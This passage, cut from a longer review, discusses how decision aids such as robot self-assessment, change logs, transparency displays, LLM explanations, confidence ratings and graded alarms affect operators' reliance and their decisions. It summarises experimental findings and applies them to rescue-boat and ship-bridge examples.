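An officer who needs two minutes to turn clear must have the warning by 0.6 km, and half the warnings given at that point are needless. If the officer could turn clear in one minute, the assistant could delay the warning until 0.7 km, and only a third would be needless. Preparing the alternative in advance saves time, which reduces false alarms and the risk that officers will stop using the assistant.

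Designers could also use two thresholds, with a silent mark on the display at 0.4 km and a sound at 0.6 km. The mark would let the officer prepare without being interrupted. This suggestion is based on an invented case, and the thresholds in the robot studies below served a different purpose.

### Tracking assumptions

The rescue condition is easy to monitor because somebody has written it down, but most machines also depend on unstated assumptions. In *assumption-alignment tracking*, designers list these assumptions and write a small program, called a checker, for as many as they can. Cao, Gautam and colleagues tried this on two simulated robots and a real robot arm in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (2023). One of the simulated robots had to find its charger using an overhead camera. Its designers had assumed, among other things, that the image had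 little noise, that the robot drove straight and that obstacles stayed still.

The software uses the checkers' results and a record of past runs to estimate the probability that the robot will finish on time. It looks for past runs with a similar pattern of violations and checks how much longer than planned they took. Suppose a robot has been driving for 60 seconds, its plan needs another 100, and the limit is 220. From a comparable point, the three closest matches took 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times as long as planned, so the predicted totals are 180, 210 and 260 seconds. Two of the three are within the limit, which gives a 67 per cent probability of success if the runs count equally, though the real method gives more weight to closer matches.

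The method uses other checkers and past runs to determine whether a breach matters. In one run, the lighting changed slightly while the robot arm was arranging blocks on a table, and the brightness checker reported a violation. Other checkers still found all the blocks, and the past runs included similar cases, so the software kept predicting success. The arm finished in just under a minute.

Cao and colleagues also added *progress checkers*, which measure quantities such as average speed and distance covered, to catch problems that the list of assumptions misses. When they made the simulated camera noisy after 60 seconds, the prediction based on assumptions fell at once, but the one based on progress took much longer to fall because the robot had started well.

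Progress was a better guide than assumptions when a person kept moving whichever block the arm was reaching for. The checker for moving objects failed, so the prediction based on assumptions remained favourable, but the progress checkers detected the problem within 30 to 40 seconds.

The most worrying result came from a simulated wheel fault. The checkers detected the violations, but the fault was worse than any in the past runs, and the software kept predicting success for some time. An operator who saw only the probability would have had no reason to step in, whereas "robot not driving straight" would have been a useful warning. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) addresses such errors by adding a second estimate of whether the first prediction is correct.

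Tracking assumptions takes a lot of work. The charger robot's own software had about 1,100 lines of code, and the self-assessment needed more than 2,700. Israelsen and Ahmed (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, object that a sophisticated system can rest on a "staggeringly large" number of assumptions, too many to identify and check. This is a fair objection to claims of completeness, but an incomplete list can still be useful. The charger robot's sensor checkers alone distinguished successful runs from failures well, even early in the task.

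### Reacting to surprise

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes *event-triggered self-assessment*, which relies on a simulator instead of a list of assumptions. Before the task, the software simulates it repeatedly and stores the range of predicted states for each moment. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction. If an observation is surprising enough, the software runs new simulations from the present state and reports a new confidence rating.

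The measure of surprise is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. It is close to 1 for an expected observation and close to 0 for a very surprising one. Conlon and colleagues set the threshold for reassessment at 0.05.

The rescue boat example shows a weakness of this measure. Suppose the software predicts the vessel's position with a standard deviation of 0.5 km. If the vessel is 0.9 km nearer boat 2 than predicted, the index is about 0.07 and the software does not reassess, although boat 2 would now arrive sooner. If the vessel is 2 km nearer boat 1 than predicted, the index is below 0.0001 and the software reassesses, although its proposal has become safer. When the tolerance is known, the system should therefore check it directly and use the surprise index to catch conditions that nobody thought to list.

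In a simulation, a robot chose between three delivery points on ground with craters and dust, making 100 attempts in each condition. When the obstacles moved after ten steps, the robot with event-triggered reassessment made significantly more deliveries than one that assessed itself only at the start. Reassessment made no difference when the obstacles stayed where the map showed them.

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024) tested seven thresholds for triggering a reassessment on a simulated robot that had 60 seconds of driving time to reach its goal. More sensitive thresholds produced more accurate confidence ratings but took more computing time. Each check for surprise took 0.003 seconds, while a reassessment took 46 seconds on average. The 60 seconds excluded this computing time, but at sea, events continue while the operator waits. A tactical system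 this slow should alert the operator immediately that the proposal is in doubt, then give the new assessment when it is ready.

The threshold experiment measured computing time, so it does not show how many interruptions a person would tolerate. The paper suggests a more sensitive threshold for a rover on Mars than for a food delivery robot in San Francisco, where needless reassessments would cause delays.

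Two online studies tested how a robot's self-assessment affects people. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot's software ran 100 simulations of a navigation task and reported its confidence above the map, on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The reports improved performance and brought participants' trust closer to the robot's real ability. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) also found that reports helped people judge when to rely on the robot, and that performance and trust both rose.

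However, people in these studies saw the report before the task began, so they did not have to abandon a plan halfway through because the rating had dropped. The 2024 paper includes ten live runs in which this did happen, but its first author acted as the supervisor. A cardboard box blocked the robot, the rating fell to "very bad confidence", and the author steered around the box and handed control back. The runs show that the loop works on a real robot, but not what a supervisor who knew nothing about the box would have done.

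### Changes that operators miss

Even trained operators find it hard to notice for themselves when a condition lapses. Smallman and St. John explain why in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*. Tactical displays typically show only the current situation, so an officer who has looked away must compare it with a memory of the earlier one. In their 2003 experiment, participants were also overconfident about spotting changes and underestimated how much automatic detection would help.

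An obvious remedy is to replay the missed period at high speed. St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, suggest that replay appeals to people because it is familiar and realistic. But the viewer still has to find the important change among everything else that moves. At ten times normal speed, replaying a two-minute absence also takes 12 seconds, during which the real situation keeps changing.

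St. John and colleagues found that a text list of changes helped people recover from interruptions more than replay did. Their tool, CHEX (Change History EXplicit), detects changes automatically and lists them in a table.

However, in a later air-warfare simulation, where participants had to protect their own ship as well as spot changes, the CHEX table made them more likely to miss changes, probably because reading it took attention away from the radar. A log is probably most useful just after an interruption, when the officer has a reason to consult it. An officer busy with other work needs a warning about the one change that affects the current proposal.

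### When the reason changes

A revised proposal often comes with a new reason, and the change of reason may itself affect whether people rely on the system. Suppose a coordinator reads "Boat 1, because it is nearer" and a minute later "Boat 1, because boat 2 has engine trouble". The coordinator may think the system is responding to new information, or that it is producing reasons for a choice already made.

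Research on reliance offers little help here. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. Twenty of them used novices. Measures intended to improve reliance had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. The review does not classify the experiments by whether the explanation changed from one piece of advice to the next.

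An experiment on this would need to hold the quality of the advice constant. Two groups could receive the same sequence of proposals, but the reasons would stay the same for one group and change for the other. A third group could get the changing reasons with a note explaining each change, such as "new report: boat 2 has engine trouble". If the note restored reliance on correct proposals without increasing it on wrong ones, this would show that operators mind the lack of explanation more than the change itself.

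Such an experiment would also have to record decisions after a proposal lapses. A coordinator who accepts boat 1 while it is the right choice answers correctly. If the coordinator then ignores a correct withdrawal of the proposal, a measure based only on the first answer would miss this overreliance.

### What a withdrawal notice should include

Suppose a new report puts the vessel 1 km nearer boat 2 before either boat has left. Boat 1 would now take 19.5 minutes and boat 2 would take 19. A useful notice might read:

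"Boat 1 is no longer the fastest because the vessel is 1 km nearer to boat 2 than reported. Boat 2 would arrive 30 seconds before boat 1. Either boat can still arrive within 20 minutes, but boat 2 must leave within 1 minute to do so."

Naming the failed condition gives the coordinator something specific to check, for instance by asking the vessel to confirm its position, whereas "very bad confidence" would not. The wheel fault supports naming the condition, since the checkers detected the problem while the overall prediction remained wrong. The results with CHEX also suggest that people can use an explicit written description of a change, at least after an interruption. But neither line of work tested notices that withdrew a proposal.

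The case for stating what still holds and how much time is left rests on design reasoning. A coordinator who knows that boat 1 would still arrive within 20 minutes may decide that a gain of 30 seconds is not worth changing the orders. Without that information, the coordinator could take "boat 1 withdrawn" to mean that boat 1 is useless. Knowing the time limit, the coordinator can tell whether there is time to question the new report before acting on it.

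With only a few seconds left, the coordinator cannot read four sentences, so the notice should begin with the new action and its deadline ("Boat 2, leave within 1 minute") and then state the failed condition. If the system has no replacement ready, it should still withdraw the proposal to send boat 1 and give the time by which the coordinator must choose.

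## What explaining the reasons does to operators' decisions

An operator who can see why a system proposes an action should find it easier to accept good proposals and reject bad ones. Experiments, mostly on students directing simulated uncrewed vehicles, support this fairly well for good proposals. For bad ones, the benefit seems to depend largely on whether the mistake is in the stated reasons or comes from something the system didn't know.

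### Two vehicles and a fallible adviser

In the most common version of the task, the participant sends one of two uncrewed vehicles to search an area. Each vehicle has a score for journey time, for fuel consumption and for how easily others could discover it, and lower is better on all three. The weights given to the scores differ between missions, for example 80, 10 and 10 per cent. A map shows thunderstorms and other conditions, which change a vehicle's scores only if they lie on its path. The Recommender lists its recommended vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. The participant usually has 30 or 60 seconds to choose, and then learns which plan was right.

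Suppose journey time has 80 per cent of the weight, so that it practically decides the matter. Vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 25, but a storm on vehicle 1's path adds 8 minutes. Vehicle 2 is the better choice. The Recommender overlooks the storm and proposes vehicle 1. With displays like those of Gegoff and colleagues and Tatasciore and colleagues, the participant could catch the mistake as follows:

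| Transparency | What the participant sees | How to catch the mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | The weights, and vehicle 1 as Plan A | Work out both journey times from the map |
| Medium | Also the final scores, as bars of 20 and 25 minutes | Notice that 20 minutes leaves out the storm |
| High | Also a symbol for each condition counted, with the minutes it added | Notice that vehicle 1's bar has no storm symbol |

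The bars also almost show a tolerance. Vehicle 1 leads by 5 minutes, so anyone who spots the missing storm can see that 8 extra minutes would reverse the choice. But when two scores have equal weight, the bars don't show the combined lead, so the participant has to work it out.

### When the adviser lacks a piece of information

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, used an earlier task of this kind. Participants directed air, ground and sea vehicles, and a software agent offered a preferred plan and an alternative for each mission. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions. In one block the agent gave only its plans, and in another it added the reasons for them, such as a vehicle's speed or sensor coverage. In the third it also stated what was uncertain, as in "It is uncertain how fog will affect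 speed".

The agent's preferred plan was wrong in three of the eight missions in each block because the agent had not considered outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, that the participant had received in a message. The percentages below come from Bhaskara (2017), *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence research agency. The other rows are calculated from those percentages and are approximate because they use group averages.

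| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons and uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Correct rejection rate | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.34 | −0.17 |
| Right decisions in 8 missions | 5.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

The reasons improved both kinds of decision by about the same amount. Stating the uncertainty barely increased the hit rate but raised the correct rejection rate by 14 percentage points. Participants didn't take longer or report a higher workload at the higher levels. They trusted the agent's choices more at the highest level than at the lowest.

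These are the best results for transparency in this line of research, and the set-up probably helped. The reasons the agent gave were always accurate, though they could be incomplete. A participant who read that the agent had chosen a vehicle for its speed, and knew that the commander cared about something else, only had to notice the mismatch.

In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) followed this up with a base-defence task and the same three kinds of display. Participants again performed better with more transparency, and their trust matched the agent's reliability more closely. Their workload didn't rise significantly, but this time they responded more slowly, which Stowers and colleagues attribute to the extra reading.

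An earlier experiment by Stowers's team, which Bhaskara describes, came closest to stating a validity condition. Its messages about uncertainty each gave an unknown and the agent's assumption about it. In one example, the length of a search was uncertain and the agent assumed the man would be found quickly. Hit rates were highest with these messages, but participants rated the display with them the least usable. The team did not report whether either difference was significant, so the idea still needs a proper test.

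### When the reasons contain the mistake

The Recommender instead leaves out a storm or adds the wrong number of minutes, and the error appears in the reasons it displays. The participant has to check those reasons against the map.

Gegoff and colleagues gave 193 people 120 missions each. The Recommender was reliable on 65 per cent of missions for half the participants and on 90 per cent for the other half. Within each half, some saw only the final scores (medium transparency) and some saw the full calculation (high transparency).

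When participants saw only the final scores, those with the less reliable Recommender had a lower hit rate than those with the more reliable one. When they saw the full calculation, reliability made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency protected participants against disuse. That may be too strong, because accepting a correct plan did not count as a hit if the participant missed a harmless error. The full calculation makes such errors easier to spot, so the hit rate could rise even if people accepted the same plans.

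Seeing the full calculation did not help people reject wrong plans. Participants with the more reliable Recommender rejected 65 per cent of wrong plans when they could see the full calculation and 67 per cent when they saw only the final scores. Participants with the less reliable Recommender rejected 76 per cent when they could see the full calculation. People seem to have checked the reasons less carefully when the advice was usually right, although the experiment did not record where they looked.

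Most transparency studies vary the reasons shown but always give a recommendation, so they can't show whether the extra information would be just as useful alone. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately. Their 142 participants saw either no extra information, the final scores or the full calculation. Each person did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without.

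The recommended vehicle was the right one 82.5 per cent of the time, so a participant who always accepted the recommendation would have got that score. With only a recommendation, participants scored about 85 per cent, close to the 86 per cent people had scored in practice missions without any help, so the recommendation alone seems to have added very little. With a recommendation and extra information, they scored 91 per cent.

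Without a recommendation, the extra information made no significant difference to accuracy. The experiment does not establish whether reasons help only in combination with advice, because a direct test of whether the benefit differed with and without a recommendation was also not significant.

Gegoff and colleagues expected people to examine the information more closely when they had no recommendation. Without one, people did judge the information's accuracy slightly better, at 94 per cent against 93 with one. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than one mission in 60.

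In both experiments, people were faster with the full calculation than with only the final scores, although it put more on the screen:

| | 2023, final scores | 2023, full calculation | 2025, final scores | 2025, full calculation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s | 19.9 s | 15.7 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 | 59.3 | 52.9 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | No difference | No difference | 2.14 | 2.57 |
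| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 64.8 | 57.4 | 62.6 |

Participants who see a final score without its working have to redo the sum, whereas they can compare a symbol and a number directly with the map. This is useful to designers, who might otherwise cut the working to save space. Still, people in the 2025 experiment were fastest with no extra information, at 14.2 seconds, so reasons add a little time even in a good format.

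### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments with the vehicle task, including two that had found little benefit. On average, higher transparency raised the hit rate and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload, and raised trust and usability. It did not raise the correct rejection rate, and it made people more inclined to agree with the Recommender. All six experiments came from one research group and used much the same task, so the pooled result is solid evidence about this task but weaker evidence about others.

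The simplest explanation is that accepting takes less work than rejecting. If the symbols and numbers match the map, the participant can accept at once. If something doesn't match, the participant must correct the score and then work out whether the correction changes which vehicle is better. In the example above, an overlooked 3-minute delay would still have left vehicle 1 ahead. A display that showed how much the lead could shrink before the choice reversed would remove the need to work this out, but none of these experiments tried one.

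Another likely cause is that people check less when the reasons are in front of them. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could check the advice with a calculator, at a financial penalty. With more transparency they used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. When the stakes were higher, they checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice. Psychologists call the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking it oneself *automation bias*. A neat display of reasons may encourage this habit by making the advice look as if someone has already checked it.

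Professionals may also verify a system's proposals less when the system is more transparent. In one experiment covered by *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), airline pilots did so when evaluating a flight planner's proposals for diverting aircraft to other landing sites.

Gains in rejection are also hard to detect because few of the proposals are wrong. If a participant sees 50 proposals and 80 per cent are correct, only 10 are wrong. Changing one decision on a wrong proposal shifts that person's correct rejection rate by 10 percentage points, while changing one on a correct proposal shifts the hit rate by only 2.5. An improvement in rejection therefore has to be larger to be distinguished from chance. This can't explain the increased tendency to agree, which was distinguishable from chance.

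This leaning toward accepting proposals is not necessarily harmful. In one of the two 2025 experiments, c, which is lower when the leaning is stronger, was −0.30 with low transparency and −0.48 with high transparency. If accepting a wrong proposal and rejecting a correct one are equally serious, the best value here is roughly −0.75, so giving the full reasons moved participants in the right direction. If accepting a wrong proposal is four times as serious, the same shift makes their decisions worse.

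### Information that creates doubt without settling it

Extra information did the most striking harm in an experiment where reasons alone had worked very well. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had participants guide a three-vehicle convoy through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering questions from their command. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three missions. Six were wrong, and participants could tell from messages their command had sent.

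One group of 20 saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog on the planned route. The last group saw the suggestion, the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as 1, 4 or 6 hours.

| | Suggestion only | With the reason | With the reason and its age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct suggestions rejected, of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
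| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

The reason cut the number of wrong suggestions accepted by about two-thirds, and the age of the report undid most of that gain. The differences in correct suggestions rejected were not significant. Decision times and workload hardly differed between the groups. (The simulation paused while participants decided, so they had no deadline to meet.)

The reason helped people reject bad advice but had no effect on how they responded to good advice, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in the vehicle task. As in Mercado's experiment, the mistake came from outside the agent's reasoning. A participant who read "dense fog" and had a message from command saying the area was clear could see the conflict without any arithmetic. This may be the main reason the two lines of research disagree about rejection, though no single experiment has compared both kinds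 of mistake.

The trust scores are a reason not to measure success by trust. The group that made the fewest mistakes when RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong trusted it least, and significantly less than the group that also saw the age of the report.

Wright and colleagues had expected the age of the report to cause trouble because it is ambiguous. A four-hour-old report of fog may no longer be true, and the display didn't show how old was too old. In the terms used here, participants saw something like a margin of error without the tolerance. Unable to resolve this doubt, many of them apparently deferred to the agent. A message such as "fog reported 4 hours ago; if it has cleared, stay on the planned route" would have shown them what to check, but it is unknown whether it would have restored the benefit.

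Operators need an explanation less when they can already see both options. In a further experiment, where participants also had information about the alternative route, giving reasons had little effect on how often they accepted wrong suggestions. Differences between individuals mattered more.

Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) are often cited for a similar finding about uncertainty. According to Bhaskara, their participants watched a simulated robot accompany a squad of soldiers, and the experimenters paused the simulation to ask them what was going on. Adding predicted outcomes to the robot's reasons improved participants' understanding of its reasoning and of what would happen next. When the display also showed uncertainty, their scores were no longer significantly better than with less information.

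Bhaskara suggests that too much information may overwhelm the operator. However, Selkowitz and colleagues did not find significantly worse scores with uncertainty than without it, so the loss may be smaller than it sounds. The format was also demanding, since participants had to read one solid red block beside a half-transparent one as meaning that resource use would certainly be low and might be moderate. Participants only watched the robot and had no proposals to accept or reject.

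Whether operators can use the added information seems to matter more than how much of it they get. The amount alone does not convincingly explain all of these results, since Mercado's participants did best with the most information and Gegoff's were faster with the full calculation than with part of it. Mercado's statement of uncertainty named a factor that participants could compare with the messages they had.

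### Letting operators choose

If reasons sometimes help and sometimes get in the way, one compromise is to show them only on request. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this on 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another. Each student did 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high transparency, and 50 in which they could choose the level. The researchers hoped that people would read the reasons more carefully if they had asked for them.

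Participants chose high transparency on only 41 per cent of missions, although it took no extra time and didn't clutter the screen. Thirty-three of the 161 never chose it and 16 always did. In the experiment that asked about difficulty, participants gave an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10 to the missions on which they wanted the reasons, and 3.9 to the others. They chose high transparency on 40 per cent of high-risk missions and 37 per cent of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference.

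Having the choice did not make decisions more accurate than either fixed display. In one experiment it was also associated with a higher workload, perhaps because choosing is a small task in its own right. A system that shows its validity conditions only when operators press a button would probably have the same problem. Operators can judge when a mission looks hard, but the danger is a wrong proposal on a mission that looks easy, because they then have no reason to press the button.

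Practice seemed to matter more than choice. In the experiment with 88 students, the full reasons gave no advantage to people who saw them in their first block of 50 missions. In the last block, people who saw the full reasons were faster and better at telling right plans from wrong ones. Short experiments may therefore underestimate how much reasons help an operator who uses the same display every day.

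### Explanations written by a language model

A large language model, software that generates text, can explain any recommendation in fluent prose. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how such explanations affect decisions. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. It was right about 67 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the topic and the instructions. The 320 participants saw the facts of each case and the prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

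No style of explanation made people more accurate. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and slightly persuasive text seemed to have a similar effect. In an exploratory analysis, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with correct ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at sensing when it was wrong.

This task was not tactical, and the participants were members of the public with no deadline. The explanations also came from a model that is now old. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and expected similar results, but did not repeat the experiment with people.

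In the vehicle task, an operator can check a storm symbol with "+8" beside it against the map. A written explanation that a student will pass because the family is supportive and absences are few doesn't help the reader check the prediction, since those facts are true whether or not the student passes. The model can write an equally smooth paragraph for a wrong prediction. If a tactical system uses a language model to word its reasons, the text should at least contain the values that the proposal depends on, so that an operator can compare them with the display.

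Prose also takes time to read. The explanations appeared word by word, and the researchers started timing only when the text was complete, but people who saw the extremely persuasive version still took much longer to answer. For an officer with 20 seconds, reading the explanation would also use up some of that time.

### From students to ship's officers

Most of these findings come from beginners. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched two decades of research and found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work that met their criteria. Twelve used students or members of the public. Apart from two studies of car drivers, only two tested the professionals the system was meant for.

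In the six experiments where people responded to proposals, workload never rose with transparency. Three found that people made better use of correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones, and one found no effect. Response times went up in one, down in two and stayed the same in another. The review found no experiment in which decisions became less accurate, but it excluded technical reports such as the one by Wright and colleagues, in which added information did reduce accuracy.

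Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments with licensed nuclear operators, which the review also covers, suggest that the placement of information matters for experts too. When information about the automation appeared beside the equipment it controlled, operators responded faster and detected more deviations. When a plant-wide automatic system had separate displays, operators detected fewer. They may have had too little attention to watch both the plant and the software. On a ship's bridge, this would favour drawing the reasons for a course change on the chart the officer already uses.

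For collision avoidance at sea, the review suggests showing which objects a system has detected, how it has classified them, which ones pose a risk, and which manoeuvres it has evaluated. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, studied this with 34 navigators, who interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Navigators are a better sample than students for judging whether officers understand such a display. The design is less suited to measuring overreliance, because interpreting a system's information is a different task from deciding whether to follow it.

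The ship task in *Transparent systems, opaque results* is closer to the vehicle experiments. In one of its experiments, 56 psychology students steered through 40 encounters with advice from a system called Caskade. Caskade weighed how far each turn would clear the other ship, how efficient the turn was and whether it obeyed the collision regulations. It advised a turn in 32 encounters and was right in 24. Participants in the transparency condition saw its confidence in each recommendation, which was generally lower in harder encounters. The difference between the two clearances, like the rescue boats' lead, would show how large an error in the other ship's position would make the advice wrong, which a confidence rating alone does not show.

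## What confidence ratings and admitted limits do to trust

A confidence rating implies that the aid may be wrong. Designers hope that operators will check the doubtful proposals and accept the rest, but fear that they will stop trusting the aid. In experiments, ratings clearly change what people do, but improve decisions only in some tasks. People lose little trust in an aid when its possible error is given as a number, and rather more when it is described in a vague sentence.

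### What makes a rating informative

A rating is *calibrated* if proposals rated 90 per cent turn out right 90 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other rating. A calibrated rating can still be useless. An aid that is right three times in four could show "75 per cent" beside every proposal and be perfectly calibrated, but the ratings would not help the operator decide which ones to reject.

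The effect of ratings on decisions also depends on how high they are. An operator with no other evidence should accept a proposal if its chance of being right is above a break-even value, W/(W + R), where W is the harm from accepting a wrong proposal and R the harm from rejecting a correct one. If both are equally harmful, the break-even value is 50 per cent. If accepting a wrong proposal is three times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, it is 75 per cent. The operator should then accept a proposal rated 90 per cent but reject one rated 60 per cent, whereas both would be acceptable at the 50 per cent threshold.

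### Pilots and icing

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested confidence ratings on 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator with an aid that advised on ice building up on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others had a graph of its current confidence, which could be high, variable or low.

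Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. However, many reported that they rejected all low-confidence advice, including correct advice.

Rejecting low-confidence advice was sensible in that simulator because, as Tatasciore and colleagues point out, the aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent of the time when it was low. If the two levels came up equally often and a pilot had to choose between two responses with no other evidence, a pilot who accepted all the advice would be right 57 per cent of the time. Choosing the other response whenever confidence was low would raise this to 82 per cent.

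But an aid that has only two options and is wrong three times in four should propose the other one. Part of the graph's benefit may therefore have come from letting pilots make a correction the aid should have made itself. It is less clear how much a rating helps when even the doubtful proposals are more likely right than wrong.

### Ratings of 60 and 90 per cent

Tatasciore and colleagues tested that case with the vehicle-selection task from the previous section. Each of the 131 students completed 200 missions, with 25 seconds per mission and a Recommender that was right 75 per cent of the time. For 67 of the students, the Recommender labelled each proposal "somewhat confident" (60 per cent) or "highly confident" (90 per cent), and the proposals were right at exactly those rates.

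The ratings produced no overall gain. Students who saw them had a hit rate of .89 and a correct rejection rate of .72, compared with .88 and .73 for those who didn't. Students with ratings made about 85 right decisions in 100, and those without made about 84. Decision times, workload, trust and usability did not differ significantly either.

Within the group that saw ratings, though, the label made a clear difference. The table gives averages over both levels of transparency. The best-bias row uses the formula ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′, where p is the chance that the proposal is correct, and assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

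| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals per 100 missions | 30 correct, 20 wrong | 45 correct, 5 wrong |
| Hit rate | .87 | .91 |
| Correct rejection rate | .74 | .64 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Best bias | −0.22 | −1.22 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Students accepted more of the Recommender's proposals, both correct and wrong, when these were labelled high-confidence. The label made them no better at telling correct proposals from wrong ones, since the small difference in d′ was not significant.

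By this calculation, the students agreed too little. Their bias was almost ideal for the doubtful proposals but well short of ideal for the confident ones. To get the most decisions right, they should have accepted about 98 per cent of the correct high-confidence proposals and about 63 per cent of the wrong ones. There were nine correct proposals for every wrong one, so a small rise in the hit rate outweighs a large fall in the correct rejection rate. The bias figure is rough because each student saw only five wrong high-confidence proposals per block. If accepting a wrong proposal were nine times as serious as rejecting a correct one, the best bias would be zero, and the students would have been too trusting.

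The ratings also could have helped only a little in this task, because the students could already tell good proposals from bad ones fairly well. Someone with their average sensitivity and ideal bias would make about 87 right decisions in 100 without ratings and about 89 with them. An experiment of this size could easily miss a gain that small, so the null result is weak evidence against ratings in general.

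The same labels would have been more valuable with different stakes. Suppose an operator with no other evidence loses 3 points for accepting a wrong proposal and 1 point for rejecting a correct one. Over 100 missions, the operator would lose 75 points by either accepting every proposal or rejecting every proposal. Accepting only the proposals labelled highly confident would reduce the loss to 45 points, with 15 for the wrong ones accepted and 30 for the correct ones rejected.

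Tatasciore and colleagues had also hoped that a low rating would prompt people to study the Recommender's reasons, so that ratings and transparency would work better together, but they found no sign of this. High transparency raised the hit rate from .85 to .91 without ratings and from .87 to .91 with them, while the correct rejection rate stayed at .72 to .73 throughout. One possible reason is that students used only about 11 of their 25 seconds, so they had time to check every proposal and didn't need ratings to decide which ones to check. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that ratings may be more useful to people who have other work to do at the same time.

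The students also had no reasons behind the labels to investigate, because the experimenters had assigned the labels at random among the correct and wrong proposals, in the proportions shown above. In practice, an aid's confidence is usually low for a reason that the operator may be able to investigate, such as an old position report.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested a direct prompt during vehicle missions. When participants' trust was inappropriate, a message asked them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but higher transparency did.

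### Graded alarms

An alarm with several levels is a simpler form of confidence rating, and most research on these alarms tests people doing two tasks at once. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered chemicals, which involved subtracting three-digit numbers, while an automatic check inspected 100 containers. When the check raised an alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, and they could not look at the data. A needless repair and a missed fault carried the same penalty.

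All three versions of the alarm were equally sensitive and gave 68 alerts. The first showed only red. The second divided the alerts into red alarms and yellow warnings, and the third added an amber level in between. Before the main test, the students learnt what share of the alerts at each level were real faults. The last two rows are calculated from these shares and the number of alerts that students answered.

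| | Red only | Red and yellow | Red, amber and yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red alerts answered | 38 of 68 (43% real) | 16 of 16 (88% real) | 16 of 16 (88% real) |
| Amber alerts answered | – | – | 12 of 18 (50% real) |
| Yellow alerts answered | – | 12 of 52 (29% real) | 1 of 34 (18% real) |
| Expected needless repairs | 22 | 10 | 9 |
| Expected missed faults | 13 | 12 | 9 |

Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three colours than with two, and fewer with two than with one. Nearly all of the reliable improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The difference in missed faults, which matter more for safety, was not significant.

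For the students with one colour, fewer than half of the alarms were real, so their best policy under these penalties was to ignore every alarm. That would have led to 29 mistakes, all of them missed faults, whereas the students probably made about 35. With three colours, the best policy led to about 17 mistakes, and the students came within one mistake of that.

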